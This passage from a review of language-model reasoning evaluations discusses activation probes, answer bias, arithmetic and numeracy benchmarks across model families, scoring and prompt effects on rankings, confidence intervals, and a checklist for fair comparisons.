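Both studies used single-digit problems, and Merin's result covers only those the model got right. Results may differ for questions that depend more on knowledge than on calculation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe that predicts yes-or-no answers from activations at the last token before the working. It averages the activations that preceded "yes" and those that preceded "no", then checks whether a new activation lies more in the "yes" or the "no" direction. Kudo and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind could predict answers to questions about sports but struggled with logical deduction. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports cases in which an open-weight model's working correctly accounts for a premise but its answer ignores it. Correct working in a test of counterfactual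 rules therefore does not guarantee that the model used it to reach its answer.

### Right signals behind wrong yes-or-no answers

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for a mismatch between models' internal activations and their answers to questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as one about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on items that agree with common sense, then applied it to 80 that don't. In all eight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's answer matched the one the text supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. For DeepSeek's 7B chat model, the probe was right 97.5% of the time and the model's own answers 47.5%.

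Ding and Zhang attribute the gap to models falling back on common sense, but answer bias could also explain much of it. The right answer is "yes" for 38 of the 80 items, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 47.5%, DeepSeek's exact score, and one that always answers "no" would score 52.5%. Qwen2.5-7B got 42 items wrong, as would a model that always answers "yes". But Ding and Zhang also report that Qwen rarely answered "yes", so the direction of any bias is unclear.

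The probe's score may also be too high. The probe learned from pairs of questions that swap cause and effect, so it could succeed by comparing the order of the two terms in the question with their order in the story. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the question's format partly confounds their labels, and they built stricter sets of items to remove the problem. On those sets, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain.

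Ding and Zhang's interventions gave mixed results. Removing the probe's direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations erased 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired questions, while removing a random direction erased almost none. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying the whole state from a matched common-sense item corrected 57% of the 42 wrong answers. But they did this at layer 27 of 28, where the model's output is nearly determined, so the copied state may already have contained the other item's answer.

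Changing the answer format gives more convincing evidence because it needs no probe. On items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked a yes-or-no question about whether one thing caused another, and 99% when choosing between two labelled options, one for each direction of cause. The model could use the premise, but the yes-or-no question did not elicit that ability.

### Missing knowledge or a lost signal

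Addition gives the best estimate of how often a model's activations contain the right answer when its output is wrong. The probe that predicted the right digit from Qwen3-8B's last layer corrected 42% of the model's wrong digits and made about 1% of the right ones wrong. For Qwen3-4B, it corrected 32%. In those cases, the activations held enough information to produce the right digit, but the probe is itself a small neural network, so it may have finished a calculation that the model left undone. The activations could also contain information about the remaining errors that this probe missed, as Merin's copied digits show.

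Letter counting seems to be a more extreme case. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen base models nearly always answered "1". Probes recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count but the last layers suppress it.

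Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" did not need information about which letter the question asked about. It may be detecting the word's spelling, in which the model still has to find and count the letter. They also measured suppression only on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must overtake the right one by the last layer.

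A probe can normally read an answer at an earlier layer than the model's own output step can produce it, even when the final answer is right. Wen and colleagues could read the right digit in Qwen3-4B from layer 24 of 36, but the output step, applied to intermediate layers, could not produce it until about layer 30.

When models answer multi-step questions directly, their errors come mostly from a missing calculation. Qwen2.5-7B did not carry the sub-answer forward even when its final answer was correct, and written steps help by producing that sub-answer. On causal questions that contradict common sense, most of the loss in accuracy seems to happen at the output, because a different answer format recovers nearly all of it. For sums of long numbers, a reasonable estimate is that the right digit is recoverable for a third to two fifths of the wrong ones. None of these studies measured relation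 chains or rules with exceptions, so the shares of errors from missing calculation and from loss at the output are unknown for those tasks.

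## How the tests have been used to compare models

Most comparisons between models use only their written answers. Researchers use the scores to rank model families and to measure the effects of larger size, newer releases, and training in mathematics or reasoning. People who run models at home use the scores to choose a model. Comparisons within one family usually give a clear result, but the ranking of models from different families often depends on the prompt and the scoring.

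### Families, releases and sizes

Yan and colleagues tested enough instruction-tuned models on addition to separate the effects of release date, size and family.

| Comparison | Share of sums correct |
|---|---|
| Llama, 7B class, by release | Llama 2: 19.6%, Llama 3: 33.0%, Llama 3.1: 43.3% |
| Qwen, 7B, by release | Qwen1.5: 56.3%, Qwen2: 72.5%, Qwen2.5: 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5, by size | 1.5B: 47.8%, 3B: 70.3%, 7B: 83.0%, 14B: 87.5%, 32B: 95.2%, 72B: 96.1% |

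Each new release in the 7B class raised the score by 10 to 16 points. Model family mattered more than size, since Qwen2.5-3B (70.3%) scored slightly higher than Llama 3 70B (69.2%). This comparison covers only addition, and Qwen's use of single-digit tokens may partly explain the result.

In two older Qwen releases, the 72B model scored lower than the 7B model, with 34.3% against 56.3% for Qwen1.5 and 59.1% against 72.5% for Qwen2. The larger models are probably still better at addition. The judge that graded the written working marked the column-by-column addition correct in 62.3% of Qwen1.5-72B's solutions and 46.8% of the 7B model's. So in at least 28% of the sums, the judge accepted the larger model's addition but the scoring program marked its final answer wrong, possibly because the program didn't recognize the form of the answer.

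Comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself shows most clearly what the training changed. Reinforcement learning raised Eurus-2, a 7B maths model, from 83.2% to 94.1% on addition. Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 raised Llama 3.1 8B from 43.3% to 53.2%. The distilled Qwen 7B scored 8 points below Qwen2.5-7B, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Yan and colleagues didn't test.

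### Forty-nine models on three numeracy tasks

*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 49 open models from 17 families. These include general and maths-tuned language models, and some much smaller models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first makes the second true, false or neither ("Maybe"). For example, if Sam had nine dimes and his dad gave him seven, "Sam has 16 dimes now" is true. If the first sentence has "more dimes" instead of "seven", the answer is "Maybe".

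| Task | Example of a true second sentence | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | Sam has 16 dimes now | 5,869 |
| Number comparison, "more than" and "less than" | Rasik walked 20 m, so he walked less than 80 m | 9,120 |
| Number comparison, two quantities | Willy has 1,400 crayons and Lucy 290, so Willy has more | 976 |
| Number normalisation, digits and words | 16 shirts are sixteen shirts | 986 |
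| Number normalisation, units | 40 mm is 4 cm | 1,292 |

The arithmetic items come mostly from existing sets of word problems. ChatGPT turned each question and its answer into a statement, and the researchers checked the results. They made the false versions by replacing the correct number with a random one.

The language models got no solved examples and no instruction to write out steps. Mahendra and colleagues chose one of three prompts by trying them on Llama 2, which was a poor model for the purpose because Llama 2 7B scored 42.0% on the arithmetic items, while always answering "True" would score 42.3%.

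They conclude that maths-tuned models beat their general counterparts only on basic arithmetic. The table lists three pairs of models, with the general model first in each. A model that rarely or never gives one of the three answers scores much lower on macro F1.

| Model | Arithmetic, accuracy | Arithmetic, macro F1 | "Maybe" items answered correctly | "More than" items, accuracy | Digits and words, accuracy |
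|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 0.509 | 37.7% | 57.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.9% | 0.451 | 0.1% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 48.1% | 0.402 | 11.1% | 47.2% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 56.7% | 0.442 | 9.0% | 38.1% | 92.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 49.4% | 0.423 | 15.8% | 54.2% | 94.5% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | 49.8% | 0.335 | 0.0% | 49.5% | 75.4% |

The conclusion fits the DeepSeek pair fairly well but not Qwen2.5, whose maths version had the higher accuracy on all five kinds of item. Among the pairs here, maths tuning improved macro F1 on arithmetic only for DeepSeek.

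The two measures give different results because the maths-tuned models hardly ever answer "Maybe". Qwen2.5-Math-7B got only one of the 971 arithmetic items whose correct answer is "Maybe" right. On items with a definite answer, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the general model. The maths version therefore calculates better but almost never recognises that a number is missing, perhaps because its training problems nearly always had an answer. Both abilities matter for checking claims in a document, and a single score doesn't show the trade-off between them.

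Another experiment, by Mahendra and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They put ten different sets of numbers into each of 500 sentence patterns. When a model gave the same answer all ten times, the pattern was usually missing information, and the answer was usually wrong each time.

On the other tasks, larger models did little better than smaller ones. DeBERTa-v3, one of the small models trained on sentence pairs, scored 68.9% on the "more than" items, higher than every language model in the main results, but only 45.1% on arithmetic.

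### The same models in several studies

The next table gives scores for instruction-tuned models that appear in several studies. The addition scores are from Yan and colleagues, and the basic maths scores, averaged over 14 tasks, are from Srivastava and colleagues. The numeracy scores are for the arithmetic items of Mahendra and colleagues. The default-rule scores are from Kirkpatrick and Sterken and are for direct answers. The last column gives scores on Allaway and McKeown's items about new facts that support or undermine a conclusion.

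| Model | Addition | Basic maths | Numeracy, accuracy | Numeracy, macro F1 | Default rules | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | – | 42.0% | 0.235 | 51.2% | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | 27.7% | 40.8% | 0.403 | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | – | 53.9% | 0.503 | – | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 48.8% | 57.7% | 0.434 | 86.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | – | 65.1% | 0.634 | 92.7% | – |
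| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 61.4% | 55.5% | 0.509 | – | – |

The two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, rank last in every column that includes them. The order of the 2024 models varies much more between tests. Qwen2.5-7B beats Gemma 2 9B by 17 points on addition but trails it by 10 on numeracy accuracy, although both tests require adding. The addition prompt invited written working, while the numeracy prompt offered three short answers. Llama 3.1 8B is ahead of Llama 3 8B on addition but behind it on new facts, mostly because of one of the three prompts.

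Of the ten pairs of models with scores for both addition and numeracy accuracy, eight rank in the same order on both, partly because Llama 2 7B is last on each. These tests can therefore distinguish a 2023 model from a good 2024 one, but they can't show which of two good models is better at "reasoning" in general.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared their default-reasoning scores with three broader measures. The correlation was 0.72 with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, 0.50 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 0.57 with GSM8K. They infer that default reasoning is tied more closely to general performance than to knowledge or mathematics, but the correlations are too uncertain to support this. Their p-values imply that each correlation used only about 17 to 23 models. With that few models, a measured correlation of 0.50 is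 compatible with a true one from about 0.1 to 0.8, and 0.72 with one from about 0.4 to 0.9.

### Several small tasks in one suite

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, published a small test suite that combines arithmetic with state tracking but has no relation chains or changed rules. Each model answered 840 questions in the main set. Ten of the 18 models ran locally and took about an hour and a half of computing time in total to answer the main set, so a home user could repeat the test.

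In the core task, a program generates stories about three people's points, each with three to seven updates. For example, Leo has 15 points, Carol gives him 2, he loses 2 and then loses 3 more, so he ends with 12. The model must reply with only the final number, in at most 16 tokens. Another version of the same 60 questions asks for written steps and allows 512 tokens. The table gives the number of right answers.

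| Model | One-step arithmetic, of 90 | Core task, number only, of 60 | Core task, written steps, of 60 | 10 to 100 updates, number only, of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 76 | 15 | 54 | 7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 88 | 17 | 60 | 8 |
| Command R7B | 83 | 13 | 60 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 31 | 60 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90 | 14 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 56 | 60 | 21 |

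Falcon3-7B outranks both Claude models in the number-only column. Sonnet 4.5 hit the 16-token limit in all 60 replies and Opus 4.5 in 45. When they wrote out their steps, both Claude models solved every problem. The number-only score therefore depends on both how well a model tracks values and how briefly it answers.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict tool use by comparing them with results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the core task and 0.72 for one-step arithmetic, so the easier task predicted tool use better. This difference disappears when Anthropic's Claude models are excluded.

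### What can reverse a ranking

The scoring rule alone can reverse the order of two models. Hou and colleagues kept the number-only prompt, raised the limit to 512 tokens, and scored each reply under two rules. The strict rule gave credit only if the reply contained exactly one number, while the lenient rule took the last number in the reply. Falcon3-3B got 2 of 60 under the strict rule and 55 under the lenient one. Falcon3-7B got 17 under both. The smaller model wrote out its steps despite the instruction, so nearly all its replies failed the strict rule, even when the last number was correct.

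Model rankings can also depend on how a question is worded and whether models write out their reasoning. Hou and colleagues worded 30 other questions in five ways, all asking for a number. The rankings of the 18 models from two different wordings had an average correlation of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 30 right in the original wording and 27 right in a casual one. In the default-rule tests, Code Llama 7B scored far below both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B when the models answered directly, but beat both when the models wrote out their reasoning.

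In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) separated missing answers from wrong ones. Before judging correctness, they recorded whether each reply ended by itself or hit the output limit, and whether a program could find an answer in it. They ran three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, all hosted by their makers, on 150 competition maths problems and 150 science questions. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 of 450 Qwen replies to the maths problems (10.9%) before they gave an answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies (1.7%). With 8,192 tokens, no DeepSeek maths reply was cut off before giving an answer. No science reply was cut off at either limit, so the effect of a limit can depend on the task.

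Yang and Hou also checked the scoring. A program that compared the maths answers with the key put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen at the shorter limit. They then gave 164 answers that the program had marked wrong to three language models, and all three accepted 118 of them. After this correction, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

Yang and Hou warn that the recheck covered 93% of DeepSeek's failures at that limit but only 31% of Qwen's. The unequal coverage can't explain the reversal, because 49 of the 53 Qwen failures left out were cut off with no answer to recheck, and the other four could not have changed its score by as much as one point. The program's narrow criteria for a matching answer are the more likely cause, if the three judges were right.

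Differences in how models store and read numbers can also favour one model over another. A test with only 6-digit and 9-digit numbers would favour GPT-5, which Bie and colleagues found more accurate at such lengths, over a model that reads single digits. Low-bit weights usually lower scores by only a few points, but that is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Thinking modes make local comparisons harder still. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 open-weight models from 23 families on a set of cognitive tasks, with every model run through Ollama at temperature 0. Three of them wrote out reasoning and had a much larger output limit, so the researchers also compared the other 51 separately.

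Answer bias can make a model with no skill score higher than one with some skill. On the default-rule patterns, a model that always said "yes" would beat Mistral 7B by more than 20 points. The decoding setting can also reverse a ranking. Among three small models that Yan and colleagues tested on sums in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B had the fewest violations of commutativity with greedy decoding and the most with sampling.

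### What 20 questions can show

Suppose a model gets 15 of 20 questions right. The score is 75%, but a model with a lower or higher true rate could easily get 15 by luck. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a share p of n questions, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, this is (0.846 ± 0.213)/1.192, or about 53% to 89%. At one end the model fails nearly half the time, and at the other it fails about one time in nine. With 500 questions, the same score of 75% gives an interval of about 71% to 79%.

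Rankings based on 20 questions are weak evidence of which model is better. If two models both have a true accuracy of 70%, their scores will differ by three or more answers about 40% of the time. Hou and colleagues generated four sets of 15 core questions with the same program, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points across them.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Wilson intervals for the accuracy of commercial models on addition, with up to 100 sums at each length. Few of the studies described here report such intervals. Testing all models on the same questions also helps in comparing them, because the tester can look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

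### What larger models still get wrong

Larger models have failed in similar ways on longer problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested leading models of 2024 and early 2025 on counting words, evaluating logical formulas, solving word problems and planning trips. Accuracy fell when they made the problems longer without making any single step harder. When asked to count six words in a paragraph of at least 150 words, OpenAI's o1 solved 95% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 30%. On much longer paragraphs, o1 solved fewer than 40%. Each figure comes from 20 problems, so only large differences are meaningful.

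Malek and colleagues also changed famous puzzles to make them trivial. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy ones, often because they repeated steps from the famous solution. They did better when the same easy problem was about football fans. This suggests that they were recalling the original, much like the small models that learned the Alice problem but failed its variants.

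Those models are now old. Bie and colleagues tested leading 2025 models that had to write only the answer, and most still made some errors on sums of 20-digit numbers. In the 2026 study by Hou and colleagues, the core task no longer separated large models from good small ones when models wrote out their steps, since Falcon3-7B and Command R7B solved all 60 questions. Without steps, no model got more than 2 of 20 right once a story had 50 or more updates. The researchers didn't try written steps on those long stories. Length still seems to be a problem for newer models, since 2026 frontier models did no better than chance on StateBench's long texts that swap values.

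7B-class models therefore still fail more than much larger ones mostly on short problems answered without written working. The gap shrinks when models can write out their working, so a comparison that forbids this will make small models look worse than they are in ordinary use.

### What a fair comparison must report

- The exact version of each model, the number of bits per parameter and the software that ran it.
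- The full prompt, including any solved examples, and whether the models could write out their working.
- The decoding setting, the output limit and the number of replies that ended without an answer.
- The scoring rule, with a check of answers it marked wrong that covers every model equally.
- The number of questions and an interval for each score, with all models answering the same questions.
- Separate scores for each possible answer, and the score of a model that always gives the same one.
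- Results for more than one wording and, in arithmetic, for every length of number.
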